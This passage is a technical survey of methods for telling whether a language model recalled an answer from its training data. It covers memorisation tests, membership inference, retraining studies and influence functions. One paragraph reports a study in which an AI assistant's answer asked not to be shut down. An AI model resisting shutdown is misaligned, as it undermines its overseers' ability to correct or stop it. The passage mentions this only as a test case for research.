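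The thresholds for books were even lower, ranging from 10⁻²⁷ to 10⁻²¹. Cooper and colleagues paired four books in the training data of Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, with later books by the same authors. For *The Hunger Games*, the control was *Sunrise on the Reaping*, published in 2025. The researchers removed passages that the newer books quote from older sources, including lines from Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven". They used the highest score of any remaining 50-token passage in each newer book as the threshold for the older book.

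A probability of 10⁻²¹ for 50 tokens is equivalent to about 0.38 for each token, so a model has to be right about the next token fairly often to reach it. By this standard, Llama had memorised 31.3% of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*, just over half of *The Hunger Games* (53.3%) and more than two-thirds of *The Da Vinci Code* (68.5%). In the fourth book, Joseph Finder's thriller *Killer Instinct*, only one passage exceeded the threshold.

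The book results have no guaranteed false-positive rate, because the passages overlap and are not a random sample. In them, "memorised" also covers passages that the model is very unlikely to produce. A user who prompted Llama with the right openings up to 100,000 times each could expect to extract only 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* word for word. At a thousand attempts per second, extracting a passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹ would take about seven times the age of the universe.

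A passage that fails the test may still be memorised. A different prompt might bring it out, or the passage may be both stored and easy to predict. A model has surely been trained on "to be or not to be, that is the question" thousands of times, but if the controls were other sayings that follow familiar patterns, the line might not stand out. The test limits how often an investigator wrongly claims memorisation, but not how often it misses memorised text. So when an answer fails the test, that doesn't show the model worked it out for itself.

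Cooper and colleagues criticise the deletion study by Liu and colleagues for suggesting that reproduction is unreliable evidence of memorisation, since the study's supposedly unseen text had near-duplicates in the corpus. The text did have near-duplicates, but Liu and colleagues made them central to their own explanation, and the two papers are compatible. Exact reproduction does not prove that the exact string was in the corpus, but if a model reproduces a string much more reliably than it reproduces unseen text, that is good evidence that the corpus contained the string or a close copy.

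### Two other ways to allow for predictability

Unseen controls are sometimes unavailable. Arthur Conan Doyle will not write another Sherlock Holmes story, so there is no close match for the ones that models have read. Tiwari and colleagues, who devised the "John Doe" example, avoid the problem by keeping the same ending and changing what comes before it. They calculate

P(suffix | prefix) / P(suffix)

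The prefix is the text given to the model, and the suffix is the continuation being tested. The test divides P(suffix | prefix), the probability of the suffix after that prefix, by P(suffix), estimated as the suffix's average probability after 5,000 random prefixes from the model's training data. In an invented example, a model gives "John Doe" a probability of 0.2 after "The murder was committed by" and an average of 0.05 after random prefixes. The ratio is only 4 because the name is common everywhere. An obscure name with the same probability of 0.2 but an average of 0.0001 would have a ratio of 2,000. A sequence counts as memorised only if both the ratio and P(suffix | prefix) exceed their cut-offs.

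Tiwari and colleagues checked the ratio against retraining on a small scale. For each of 50 Wikipedia sequences, they retrained a model with 124 million weights without that sequence and measured how much worse the model did on it. The results had a correlation of 0.71 with the ratio, on a logarithmic scale. The ratio is therefore reasonably useful for ranking sequences but unreliable for judging whether a particular sequence was memorised.

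With the largest versions of LLaMA and OPT, between 55% and 90% of the sequences that earlier methods would have called memorised failed the test, which suggests that they were common text. The share was highest for four-token names of people, places and organisations. Even among 50-token sequences that occur only once in the Pile, about 40% failed.

These percentages are easy to misread because the ratio corrects for how common an ending is, not for how well the prefix predicts it. A model that can add gives the correct answer to "48,317 + 26,594 =" a high probability after the sum and a tiny one after random text, so the ratio would be enormous even if the model had never seen that sum. A recalled fact can also have a low ratio. One of the lowest-scoring examples is "special prosecutor Leon Jaworski", with a ratio of 3.0. A model can hardly have deduced that Jaworski was a special prosecutor,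 so it presumably learned this from its training text. The low ratio indicates that the name doesn't depend on one particular passage, as one would expect if the model recalls a fact that appears in many passages.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, use a second model as the baseline instead. They treat a model as a text compressor. Encoding a passage takes −log₂(p) bits, where p is the probability the model assigns to it, so more probable passages take fewer bits. They divide what a model has stored into generalisation, which is knowledge of how that kind of text works, and "unintended memorisation", which is knowledge of the particular passages it trained on.

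Comparing a model with a larger reference model trained on much more data measures the model's unintended memorisation of a passage. If the reference model needs 60 bits to encode the passage and the smaller model needs only 20, the smaller model has 40 bits of unintended memorisation. If the reference model also needs 20 bits, the figure is zero. Even long text can be predictable, so a model that can do arithmetic, for instance, needs to store very little to produce the 31 digits of 2¹⁰⁰.

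Models built like GPT could store about 3.6 bits per weight when trained on random strings, which offer nothing to generalise from. The larger the training set, the less of this capacity there is for each token. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens of training text. At 3.6 bits per weight, it could store an average of about 1/500 of a bit per token, so it can memorise some passages only by retaining almost nothing specific about most others.

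Their division between memorisation and generalisation differs from the one between recall and interpolation. In the experiments on real text, the reference model's training data included all of the smaller model's training data. If both models can give Lindgren's birthplace because it appears in thousands of documents, the method counts the answer as generalisation, even though both models recall it. The method is good at finding details that one model learned from few sources, but it largely fails to detect recall of well-attested facts.

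### Testing whether a passage was in the training data

Membership inference is a related but narrower test of whether a passage was in a model's training data, usually used when nobody outside the company can search that data. Simple versions check whether the model assigns the passage an unusually high probability, so they can wrongly flag passages that are merely easy to predict.

Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, tested how well one can detect whether a passage was in a model's training data when computing power is not a constraint. They used LiRA, a method that estimates the difficulty of each passage by training many extra models. They repeatedly drew a random half of a large pool of documents and trained a model on it, so about half of these reference models were trained on any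 given passage. Each passage then had two sets of scores, one from models trained on it and one from models that were not. LiRA determines which set the score of the model under investigation fits better.

Hayes and colleagues trained more than 4,000 models, with 10 million to 1 billion weights, and used 128 reference models for most tests. But the AUROC stayed below 0.7 when models were trained on their data only once, as is common in large training runs. It was 0.699 for a model with 85 million weights and 0.553, barely above chance, for one with about a billion. Repeating the data raised the AUROC. A model with 44 million weights gave 0.620 when trained once on its data and 0.744 when trained twice on half as much.

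Earlier studies had reported around 0.8 with methods that needed far less compute. Many of those studies used text from after the model's training cut-off as the unseen set, so a detector can do well by picking up differences between older and newer text, whether or not it can tell what the model was trained on. The Wikipedia controls from 2024 carry the same risk, although Cooper and colleagues matched them for source, format and length.

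A test with a respectable average score may still be unreliable on a single passage. The AUROC varied oddly with model size, falling from 0.689 at 302 million weights to 0.547 at 489 million, then rising to 0.654 at 604 million. One possible reason, according to Hayes and colleagues, is that subtle differences between training runs may flip the verdict on some passages. They also found that passages used later in training tended to be easier to detect. The test could therefore give opposite verdicts for two models trained on the same passage because their training data came in a different order, even though the correct verdict for both is "in the training data".

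Success at membership inference did not correlate with whether the model could be made to recite a passage. Detecting that a model was trained on a passage and showing that it can reproduce it appear to rely on different traces of training. A positive membership result indicates only that the model could have recalled an answer from that passage. A search of the corpus supports the same conclusion with much more certainty.

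### Song lyrics in court

A German court decided in November 2025 whether a model had memorised particular texts. GEMA, a society that licenses music for songwriters and publishers, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs, including "Atemlos" and "Über den Wolken". GEMA's lawyers had asked chatbots based on GPT-4 and GPT-4o simple questions, such as what the lyrics of a named song were. Without searching the web, the chatbots produced the lyrics with some changes.

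In *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), a case against OpenAI, the Munich Regional Court (LG München I) held that it could establish memorisation by comparing the original song lyrics with the model's reply to a simple prompt. Both sides agreed that the lyrics had been in the training data. The court ruled out coincidence because the lyrics were too long and complex, according to the law firm Bird & Bird's summary, *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)*.

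The conclusion that the model memorised the lyrics is very plausible, but ruling out coincidence does little to support it, because the lyrics may have been predictable. A better test would ask the model for songs it can't have seen, ideally new ones by the same writers. If it produced those lyrics nearly as accurately, its match with the original songs wouldn't be evidence of memorisation. That result is hard to imagine for whole verses prompted by a title alone, but much easier to imagine for a chorus that repeats one short phrase.

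LG München I also recorded, among the facts of the case, that researchers can tell whether an output contains memorised content even without the training data, by combining measures such as how probable the text was and how certain the model was at each step. That is too optimistic as a general statement, because Hayes and colleagues had far better resources than an outside expert would have, yet their results were often close to chance. The court didn't have to rely on such measures, since nobody disputed what was in the training data.

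The ruling is not final. The judgment lists an appeal at the Munich Higher Regional Court, and the appeal was still under way at the end of July 2026, according to *KI-Urteil* (2026), a report on the German music site laut.de.

### Quotations and short answers

Lyrics suit these methods because, unlike most of what people ask models for, they are long and have an original to compare with. In *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) measured how often three fully open models copy when nobody is trying to make them. They built a faster version of OLMoTrace's search and checked every output against the full training corpus. At most 3 outputs in 10,000 were complete copies of training text at least 50 tokens long when the prompt was an ordinary sentence, compared with 14 to 52 when it was the opening of a training document. Shorter complete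 copies were more common, but many were outputs like "Thank you!".

The models copied much more when they received no prompt, and most of the copied text was licences, code and templates that occur many times in the corpus. These were base models, which had not been post-trained to act as assistants, so the rates for commercial chatbots may differ. Still, an ordinary answer will seldom contain a long copied passage to test.

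A matched comparison is possible in principle for a short factual answer, but it can miss recall when the answer is easy to guess. To test whether a model recalled that Astrid Lindgren was born in Sweden, an investigator could compare her with people the model had never read about, with similar names and a similar amount of context in the prompt. The score would be the probability the model gives to each person's true country of birth. Because "Sweden" is a good guess for anyone with a Swedish-sounding name, many of these people would score highly too, and Lindgren would probably not stand out even if the model had read her birthplace many times.

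A birthday would work much better, although it is just as short. A model trained on no text about a person has about a 1 in 365 chance of naming the right day, so a probability of 0.9 for the correct date would be far above the controls. That would be good evidence that the model had stored the date, however the training documents worded it. But the investigator would need to know the correct date beforehand, and a reader who asks a model for a birthday usually doesn't.

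## Retraining the model without the relevant text

Deleting a passage and retraining the model is the most direct way to test whether an answer depended on it. The test works for short facts as well as long quotations. It also works when nobody knows the correct answer, because an investigator can measure how far the probability of the original answer falls.

### Counterfactual memorisation

Counterfactual memorisation, the formal version of this test, is the difference between two averages:

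mem(x) = average M(x) for models trained with x − average M(x) for models trained without x

Here x is a training example, and M(x) measures how well a model does on it. In this invented example, M is the probability that a model gives to the correct ending of a sentence:

| Sentence | Three models trained with it | Three models trained without it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| An obscure botanist's date of birth | 0.90, 0.70, 0.80 | 0.01, 0.00, 0.02 | 0.80 − 0.01 = 0.79 |
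| "Astrid Lindgren was born in Sweden" | 0.97, 0.96, 0.98 | 0.96, 0.97, 0.95 | 0.97 − 0.96 = 0.01 |
| A line of garbled characters | 0.02, 0.01, 0.03 | 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.02 − 0.01 = 0.01 |

The models learned the botanist's birthday from that one sentence. The other two sentences have the same low score for opposite reasons. The models give Lindgren's birthplace correctly whether or not they were trained on the sentence, and they never learn the garbled line. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2026) therefore reports the two averages as well as their difference.

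The formula comes from Feldman and Zhang's 2020 paper on image classifiers, *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, which measured how much more often a classifier labelled a picture correctly if it had trained on that picture. Training runs vary, so estimating this difference for one picture with a standard deviation of 0.1 takes about 100 runs. Leaving out each of 50,000 pictures in turn would take millions. Instead, they trained each model on a random 70% of the pictures, so the same 2,000 to 4,000 models gave an estimate for every picture, much as LiRA's reference models do for passages of text.

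Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) applied this to text in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*. For each of three text collections, they trained 400 models with about 112 million weights, each on a random quarter of some 2 million documents. M was the share of a document's tokens that a model predicted correctly. A news item in capital letters scored 0.65, a report about a suspended school student scored 0.28, and a stock-options notice written from a template scored 0.04. Among documents with near-duplicates, those with more of them tended to score lower (a correlation of −0.39), because removing one copy leaves the others in the training data.

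Zhang and colleagues deliberately designed the measure to ignore common knowledge, such as "Paris is a city in France", and to pick out details that a model learned from one source. It is therefore a poor test for recall of well-attested facts such as Lindgren's birthplace. To test recall of such a fact, researchers have to remove every statement of it from the training data.

### Removing a fact instead of a document

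Kandpal and colleagues, who linked the frequency of entities to accuracy, also tested the effect of removing documents in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022). They sampled trivia questions with different numbers of relevant training documents, deleted all those documents and trained a new model. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents, but changed little on questions with few, which the original model could hardly answer anyway. The drop is much better evidence than a correlation would be that the model learned those facts from the documents. But the deletion removed about 30% of the corpus, which could have changed the model in other ways.

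In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) changed less text by repeating only short stretches of early training. They used OLMo 2 models with 1 billion and 7 billion weights. They reran steps (updates of the weights) 1,500 to 2,000 and 2,500 to 3,000 for the smaller model, and 150 steps from each of steps 2,000 and 3,000 for the larger one. For each stretch, they selected facts that the original model first got right at the end of that stretch and still got right much later. They tested facts like "The capital city of Greece is Athens" by having the model rank a list of candidate answers.

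They then replaced every document in the stretch that mentioned both the subject and the answer, such as "Greece" and "Athens", with an unrelated document, almost always of the same length. This changed 0.5% to 4.7% of the documents. Accuracy on the selected facts fell but stayed 30.7 to 66.5 percentage points above a baseline that always picks the most common answer to that type of question. When they replaced every document that mentioned either the subject or the answer, 17.3% to 43.7% of the total, the models did not learn the facts at all. Accuracy on other facts hardly changed, so a general decline in the models does not explain this result.

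The facts that survived the smaller intervention are weak evidence that models can infer facts missing from their training text, because the researchers left all the earlier training text untouched. The smaller model had already trained on that text for at least 1,500 steps, and the larger one for at least 2,000. A model could have been close to learning that Athens is the capital of Greece, and a little more text about Greece might have been enough to change the ranking. Nadkarni and colleagues list earlier documents as a possible explanation.

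### The Persian study

Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, avoided this problem by removing facts from all the Persian text used to train a model. They took a model with 572 million weights, already trained on English and code, and trained it further on about 60 billion tokens of Persian web text. They then tested it in Persian on 500 facts, each with one correct answer and four wrong ones. In the hard version, the wrong answers were plausible, such as other Iranian cities for the birthplace of an Iranian. In the easy version, the researchers drew them at random from the answers to similar questions.

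| Persian text used in training | Share of tokens removed | Accuracy, hard version | Accuracy, easy version |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 26.0% | 31.4% |
| All of it | 0% | 46.6% | 61.6% |
| Without sentences that mention both subject and answer | 0.61% | 40.0% | 54.2% |
| Without sentences that mention the subject | 8.50% | 32.4% | 42.4% |
| Without random sentences that mention no subject or answer | 7.79% | 47.2% | 61.4% |

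Training on all the Persian text raised accuracy in the hard version by 20.6 points over the English-only model. Removing the sentences that mention both subject and answer left 14.0 points, about two-thirds of that gain. Removing every sentence that mentions the subject left 6.4 points. As a control, the random removal deleted almost as much text as the subject removal but kept the facts, and accuracy stayed about the same. The drop therefore came from losing text about the subjects, not from training on less Persian text.

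Oji and colleagues trained only one model for each version of the text, so it is hard to say how much the results would vary between runs. The random-removal model and the one trained on the full text differ by 3 answers out of 500, which suggests the averages are fairly stable.

Knowledge from English explains some of the surviving answers, but most probably came from the remaining Persian text. Among facts that the models got wrong in English, the model trained on all the Persian text got 32.1% right in Persian. Removing the sentences with both subject and answer lowered this only to 30.1%, while removing every sentence about the subject lowered it to 24.4%, about the same as for the English-only model.

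### Why facts survive removal

The simplest explanation is that the filter missed some statements of the fact. If a document says "Einstein moved to America in 1933. He died in Princeton", a filter that checks one sentence at a time deletes neither sentence, because neither contains both "Einstein" and "Princeton". Oji and colleagues suspect that their model learned from context beyond single sentences. A filter that checks whole documents would catch this example, but could miss a document that calls Einstein "the father of relativity". It can also miss short passages in text that is mostly about something else, and models can learn effectively from such passages, according to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026). An answer that survives for any of these reasons is recalled, because the corpus still states the fact.

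The model may also combine facts from several documents. In *Taken out of context* (2023), researchers fine-tuned models on documents about invented chatbots. Some documents described a chatbot's behavior, such as replying in German, and others named the company that had released it. The researchers then asked the models to act as that company's assistant, without naming the chatbot. The models did worse than when the prompt named the chatbot, but with one prompt, GPT-3 models replied in German in most cases. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), models used indirect evidence spread across many training documents to infer facts that no single document stated. An answer reached this way counts as interpolation, even if the model recalled every fact it used.

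A model can also work out an answer from related facts. If it was trained on text about an author's schooling in Småland and her work for a Stockholm newspaper, it can infer that she was probably born in Sweden. It might infer the same from her name alone, as in the Lindgren example at the start. Both are interpolation, but the second is closer to a guess because it relies only on which answers are likely for people with similar names. The majority baseline in *Rewriting History* does not rule out such guesses, because it accounts for the most common answer to a type of question but not for clues in the particular name.

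The Persian study handles such clues better. The model trained without Persian sentences about the subjects scored 42.4% when the wrong answers were random and 32.4% when they were plausible. This 10-point difference suggests that the model could often predict roughly what kind of answer was correct, which let it rule out implausible alternatives. Plausible alternatives make these clues less useful but don't remove them completely.

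Neither study can separate the other explanations, because deleting every mention of a subject removes statements that string matching missed, related facts and links between documents all at once. The fall from 40.0% to 32.4% therefore doesn't show whether the model had been recalling the answers or inferring them. In a better experiment, researchers could first delete the statements that string matching misses, using labels like those in LMEnt, which record that "he" or "the team" refers to a particular entity. They could then delete one link in a suspected chain of facts, such as the documents that connect a company to its chatbot. If an answer survived the first deletion but not the second, that would be good evidence that the model had combined facts.

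### Adding text instead of removing it

Researchers can keep track of the relevant text more easily if they add it themselves. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. They added book passages, biographies and test questions to the training data of one model in each pair, and randomly assigned each text to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. They first deleted documents that already contained any of these texts, so they knew almost exactly how often each one appeared in the training data. They found that models memorised a text less well when it appeared the same number of times in a larger corpus.

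Training a model on added text can show that the text is enough to teach a fact, but not that an existing model learned the fact from it. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes this more limited use of the method. The model's developers found web pages relevant to benchmark questions, confirmed that training on them improved factual scores, and then checked whether their corpus already contained the pages.

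Even these experiments usually need a new training run for each question. Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, put ten experiments into a single run. They trained a model with 1.5 billion weights on 210 billion tokens, changing 1.8% of the tokens, and repeated this with models of other sizes, up to 2.7 billion weights. One experiment added texts about invented entities. Every 1,000 steps, a program measured the model's knowledge of the facts in these texts and adjusted how often the facts would appear. By the end, the model answered 25% of questions about them correctly. Five other experiments reproduced earlier findings, including Liu and colleagues' finding that models can complete passages that never appeared word for word in their training text.

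Experiments can share a training run only if they do not affect one another. Bordt and Pawelczyk tested this by training a partly trained model briefly on the data for one experiment at a time and measuring the outcomes of all the others. To check the method, they did the same with benchmarks and found clear interference. Training on the answers to one set of school science questions raised accuracy on a harder set by 6.2 points. They found no significant interference among their own experiments, though the test did not suit the verbatim completion experiment. The full run also did little harm to the model, which scored 55.15% on 10,000 unrelated questions, compared with 55.51% for a model trained without the experiments.

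This saves a lot of computing power but limits what researchers can test. A short trial can miss effects that build up over a full run, or that appear only when three or more experiments combine. The experiments have to change little text and target different behaviours. Ten removals as large as the broader one in *Rewriting History* would not fit into one run, since each could replace more than a sixth of the documents. Researchers also could not safely remove Lindgren's birthplace and her nationality in the same run, because a model could infer one from the other. A single run also doesn't show how much the results would vary from run to run.

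### Why retraining cannot check a live answer

Retraining a large commercial model even once would cost far too much just to check one answer, and one run would not be enough. *TRAP* (2026) shows that comparing a model trained with an example to one trained without it gives the right result on average. But Zhang and colleagues warn that training is so random that one pair is too noisy to measure a single example's effect, and their rankings became stable only with about 100 models. As *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) notes, exact results require retraining, so researchers have developed ways to estimate them.

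The randomness is large enough to change individual answers. Nadkarni and colleagues also tested their models on three sets of multiple-choice questions, again choosing ones that the original model got right. When they repeated the same stretch of training with the same text in the same order, the new models got only 78% to 90% of these questions right on average. They attribute the variation to the way training spreads the work across many processors. So if a model retrained without a document gives a different answer, the deletion may not be the cause. Averaging over many runs solves this, but the average describes what models trained in this way tend to do, and the one model that gave the user's answer may have learned the fact differently from most of the others.

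The result can also depend heavily on how investigators choose the text to remove. The multiple-choice questions had no simple pair of subject and answer to search for, so Nadkarni and colleagues used two search methods and replaced the 1,000 best matches for each question. One was BM25, the word-matching formula that OLMoTrace uses, and the other compared texts by meaning. On questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, the smaller model scored 89.8% when retrained on the original text. Replacing the documents that BM25 found lowered the score to 76.0%, while replacing those found by meaning lowered it only to 86.0%. An investigator who used only the search by meaning could have concluded that the answers depended little on that stretch of training text.

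## Estimating which training examples an answer depends on

An influence function uses the finished model to estimate how an output would change if one training example had been missing, without retraining. Statisticians developed the idea in the 1970s, and Koh and Liang applied it to neural networks in 2017. Checking these estimates against real retraining takes a lot of computation, even on a tiny scale. *LoRIF* (2026) measured the effect of removing each of 50 texts from a set of 1,024 by training one model on the whole set and 50 models that each lacked one text. Doing this 50 times, to average out the randomness of training, took 2,550 training runs of GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with only 124 million weights.

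### Deriving the formula

A model's loss on a text measures how badly it predicts the text. The gradient of the loss is a list with one number for each weight, which gives how quickly the loss would rise if that weight increased. Training lowers the loss by moving the weights against the gradient. The influence function follows in four steps:

1. Suppose training has reached the weights with the lowest possible total loss. The gradients of all the training examples then add up to zero. If they didn't, a small change to the weights would lower the total further.
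2. Remove one example, whose gradient is g_train. The other gradients now add up to −g_train, so the weights no longer minimise the loss.
3. Work out how far the weights must move to bring the sum back to zero. This depends on the Hessian, H, a table of numbers that describes how the total gradient changes as the weights move. A small movement Δ changes the total gradient by about HΔ, so the sum is zero again when HΔ = g_train. The solution is Δ = H⁻¹ g_train, where H⁻¹ is the inverse of the Hessian.
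4. Multiply this movement by g_query, the gradient of the loss on the answer under investigation:

influence ≈ g_query · H⁻¹ g_train

The resulting score estimates how much the loss on the answer would rise without the example. It is positive if the example made the answer more probable and negative if the example made it less probable.

The two gradients capture whether training on the example moves the weights in a direction that also makes the answer more likely. The inverse Hessian accounts for how sharply the total training loss rises as the weights move in each direction. An investigator can calculate g_query · H⁻¹ once and then multiply it by the gradient of each training example, which takes far less compute than retraining the model for each one.

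### A model with one weight

Suppose a model has a single weight, θ, and a higher value means that it favours a certain answer more strongly. Everything else in training pulls θ towards 0, which adds θ²/2 to the total loss. Each of n documents that state the answer pulls θ towards 1 and adds (θ − 1)²/2. The total loss is

θ²/2 + n(θ − 1)²/2

Its gradient is θ + n(θ − 1), which is zero at θ = n/(n + 1). The Hessian is n + 1, because the gradient rises by that much when θ rises by 1.

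| | One document | 99 documents |
|---|---|---|
| θ after training | 0.5 | 0.99 |
| Fall in θ after removing one document | 0.5 | about 0.0001 |
| The formula's estimate of that fall | 0.25 | 0.0001 |
| Fall in θ after removing every document | 0.5 | 0.99 |

With one document, the formula gives only half the true effect because it uses a Hessian of 2, which still includes the removed document's contribution, while the remaining loss has a Hessian of 1. With 99 documents, one document's contribution hardly matters, so the estimate is very accurate, but the effect is tiny. The answer depends entirely on the documents as a group, since θ would be 0 without them, but removing any one of them hardly changes it. Counterfactual memorisation misses facts that appear in many documents for the same reason.

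Adding up the scores doesn't solve this, because the 99 estimates sum to 0.0099, a hundredth of the true effect of removing all the documents. When documents are added instead, the sum is too large. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) points out that two near-duplicates can each look highly influential even though adding both has about the same effect as adding one. In the one-weight model, if training starts with none of the documents, the formula predicts that each would raise θ by 1, so 99 of them would raise it by 99. They actually raise it by 0.99. The paper's proposed correction for such overlaps predicted the effects of removing groups much better than earlier influence methods did.

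*When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?* (2026) proves that in a simplified model of learning, where one example of each kind is enough, every example has a removal value of exactly zero as long as another of its kind remains. The Shapley value, a method from game theory, instead divides the credit among the examples by averaging what each one contributes over every order in which they could arrive. In the one-weight model, each of the 99 documents would get a Shapley value of 0.01, about 100 times its removal effect, and the values would add up to 0.99. Calculating Shapley values exactly would mean training models on every possible subset of the examples.

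### What each method approximates

The Hessian has an entry for every pair of weights, so a model with a billion weights has a Hessian with 10¹⁸ entries. That is too many to store, so practical methods replace the Hessian with something simpler.

Gradient similarity (GradSim) compares the two gradients directly, without the Hessian. It ignores how sharply the training loss rises as each weight changes, so a few weights with large gradients can dominate the score.

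*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) introduced TrackStar, which keeps a rough version of the Hessian. TrackStar first divides each weight's gradient by the typical size of that weight's gradients. It then compresses the billions of numbers in each gradient to 65,536 by combining them at random, which roughly preserves how similar two gradients are. From the compressed gradients, it estimates a Hessian that reduces the importance of patterns common to all the questions, such as the wording of a template. Finally, it scales every gradient to the same length so that long passages with large gradients don't rank highest for every question. The resulting similarity score, from −1 to 1, is useful for ranking passages but no longer estimates how much the loss would change.

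EK-FAC stays closer to the original formula. It assumes that changing one layer does not affect the gradients of another, which splits the Hessian into a separate block for each layer. But a layer with 4,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs has 16 million weights, so its block would have 256 trillion entries. K-FAC, the simpler version, replaces the block with two tables of 16 million entries each. One describes how the layer's inputs vary together, and the other does the same for the gradients at its outputs. This treats the inputs and the output gradients as unrelated. EK-FAC corrects the result with about one extra number per weight, taken from how much the gradients actually vary.

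### Where the assumptions fail

The formula would be unreliable for neural networks even with an exact Hessian. The derivation assumes that the loss has a single minimum, that training has reached it and that removing an example moves the weights only slightly. A neural network's loss has many minima, and developers usually stop training before reaching any of them. The Hessian may not have an inverse, so researchers add a small constant to it, called damping, which in effect penalises movement away from the current weights.

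Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) measured how much each problem matters in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* They divided the gap between influence estimates and retraining into five parts:

- **Starting point:** retraining starts from random weights, but the formula starts from the trained ones.
- **Damping:** the penalty keeps the estimated weights close to the current ones.
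- **Unfinished training:** further training would change the weights even if nobody removed anything.
- **Straight-line approximation:** the formula extends a local slope, although the true effect may curve.
- **Calculation error:** software only approximates the product with the inverse Hessian.

The first three accounted for most of the gap in every kind of neural network they tested, including a small language model. The table shows how well influence estimates correlated with three measured effects of removing a training example, in networks that classify handwritten digits. A correlation of 1 is perfect agreement.

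| Network | Retraining from scratch | Continuing from the trained weights | Adjusting the finished model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple two-layer network | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

The last column is what Bae and colleagues call the proximal Bregman response function. It describes how the finished model changes when it is made to do worse on one example, while its weights and its predictions on the training data are kept as close as possible to what they were. They conclude that influence functions estimate this change accurately, but that it differs from what people usually want to know.

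The correlations are rough because each network had only 20 removals, but the pattern is clear. Answering the different question is fine for some purposes, such as finding mislabelled training data. It is less suitable for studying recall, because the examples a finished model is still sensitive to may not be the ones that taught it the answer. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, similarly argue that data that helped a model form an ability may add little once the model has learned from it.

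Some methods therefore use the whole course of training, not only the final weights. They replay the recorded steps and estimate how skipping an example at one step would have changed the final model. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that a major error in these methods was assuming plain gradient descent. Developers usually train language models with AdamW, which adjusts the step size for each weight and carries over part of earlier steps.

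Correcting this raised the rank correlation with the true effects from 0.48 to 0.84 for GPT-2 at a low learning rate (the setting that controls the size of each training step). For a version of Llama with about a billion weights, the correlation rose only from 0.16 to 0.28 at the highest learning rate tested. The true effects were measured by skipping an example at one step and repeating everything else exactly, which is a narrower test than removing every copy of a document and retraining from scratch.

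### What influences large models

In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), Grosse, Bae and colleagues used EK-FAC to apply influence functions to language models with up to 52 billion weights. The largest model studied this way before was an image model with 300 million. In one of the answers they tested, an AI assistant asked not to be shut down. For a model with 810 million weights, the most influential texts merely shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the answer. For the largest model, the most influential text was a scene from a science fiction novel in which the computer Hal asks its crew to stay.

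Influence was uneven but not limited to a few sequences. In a model with 22 billion weights, the top 1% of sequences accounted for between 12% and 52% of the positive influence, depending on the question. An influence score of 1 would mean adding another copy of a sequence multiplies the probability of the whole answer by about 2.7. Scores above 0.1 were rare, and none of the sequences for the eight plotted questions reached 1.

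Grosse and colleagues reasonably conclude that typical outputs do not come from memorising a handful of sequences, but this doesn't rule out recall from many sequences. A fact stated in 10,000 documents and a skill learned from 10,000 different exercises could both produce thousands of small influence scores.

They also found that word order had a surprisingly large effect. A training text had significant influence only if phrases related to the question came before phrases related to the answer. A document that mentions "Stockholm, the capital of Sweden" might therefore score near zero for the question "What is the capital of Sweden?", even though the document states the answer.

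Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) directly compared factual questions with reasoning questions in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They used two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights, and gave each 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones, such as finding the slope of a line between two points. Ranking the whole corpus for one question would have taken about as much computing power as pretraining, so they ranked a sample of 5 million documents, or 2.5 billion tokens.

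For the smaller model, the answer appeared in the top 500 documents for 55% of factual questions and 7.4% of mathematical ones. For the larger model, it appeared for 30% of factual questions and none of the mathematical ones. Ruis and colleagues think the larger model's percentage for factual questions was lower because it was asked more obscure ones, such as what year the Beinecke Library opened.

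Many answers to individual steps in the arithmetic questions were in the sample, but they ranked below the top 500. The documents that ranked highly for slope questions often explained how to calculate a slope or contained code that does so. This is good evidence that the models had learned a method, although the researchers ignored the influence of later training on example answers.

### Could concentrated influence reveal recall?

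A test based on these results would classify a single answer as recalled if a few documents hold most of the influence, and as interpolated if the influence is spread over many. The test would need to define "spread", which can refer to the amount of influence each document has or to the share held by the top documents, because these two measures can disagree.

Suppose the documents behind a factual answer have a total influence of 10, and the top document accounts for 2 of it. The documents behind a calculation have a total influence of 1, and the top document accounts for 0.4. The calculation's top document has much less influence in absolute terms, but it accounts for a larger share of the total, 40% rather than 20%.

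Ruis and colleagues found this kind of disagreement. After they adjusted for how much information each answer contained, influence was usually lower for reasoning than for facts, which suggests that the models relied less on each document when reasoning. In the larger model, however, the top documents held a larger share of the positive influence for reasoning than for facts, so a test that treated a high share as a sign of recall would tend to give the wrong result. Noise may explain some of this, since the top document for the reasoning question with the most concentrated influence was unrelated to the question. The researchers also suggest that models may need to see a fact many times to memorise it, which would spread the influence over more documents.

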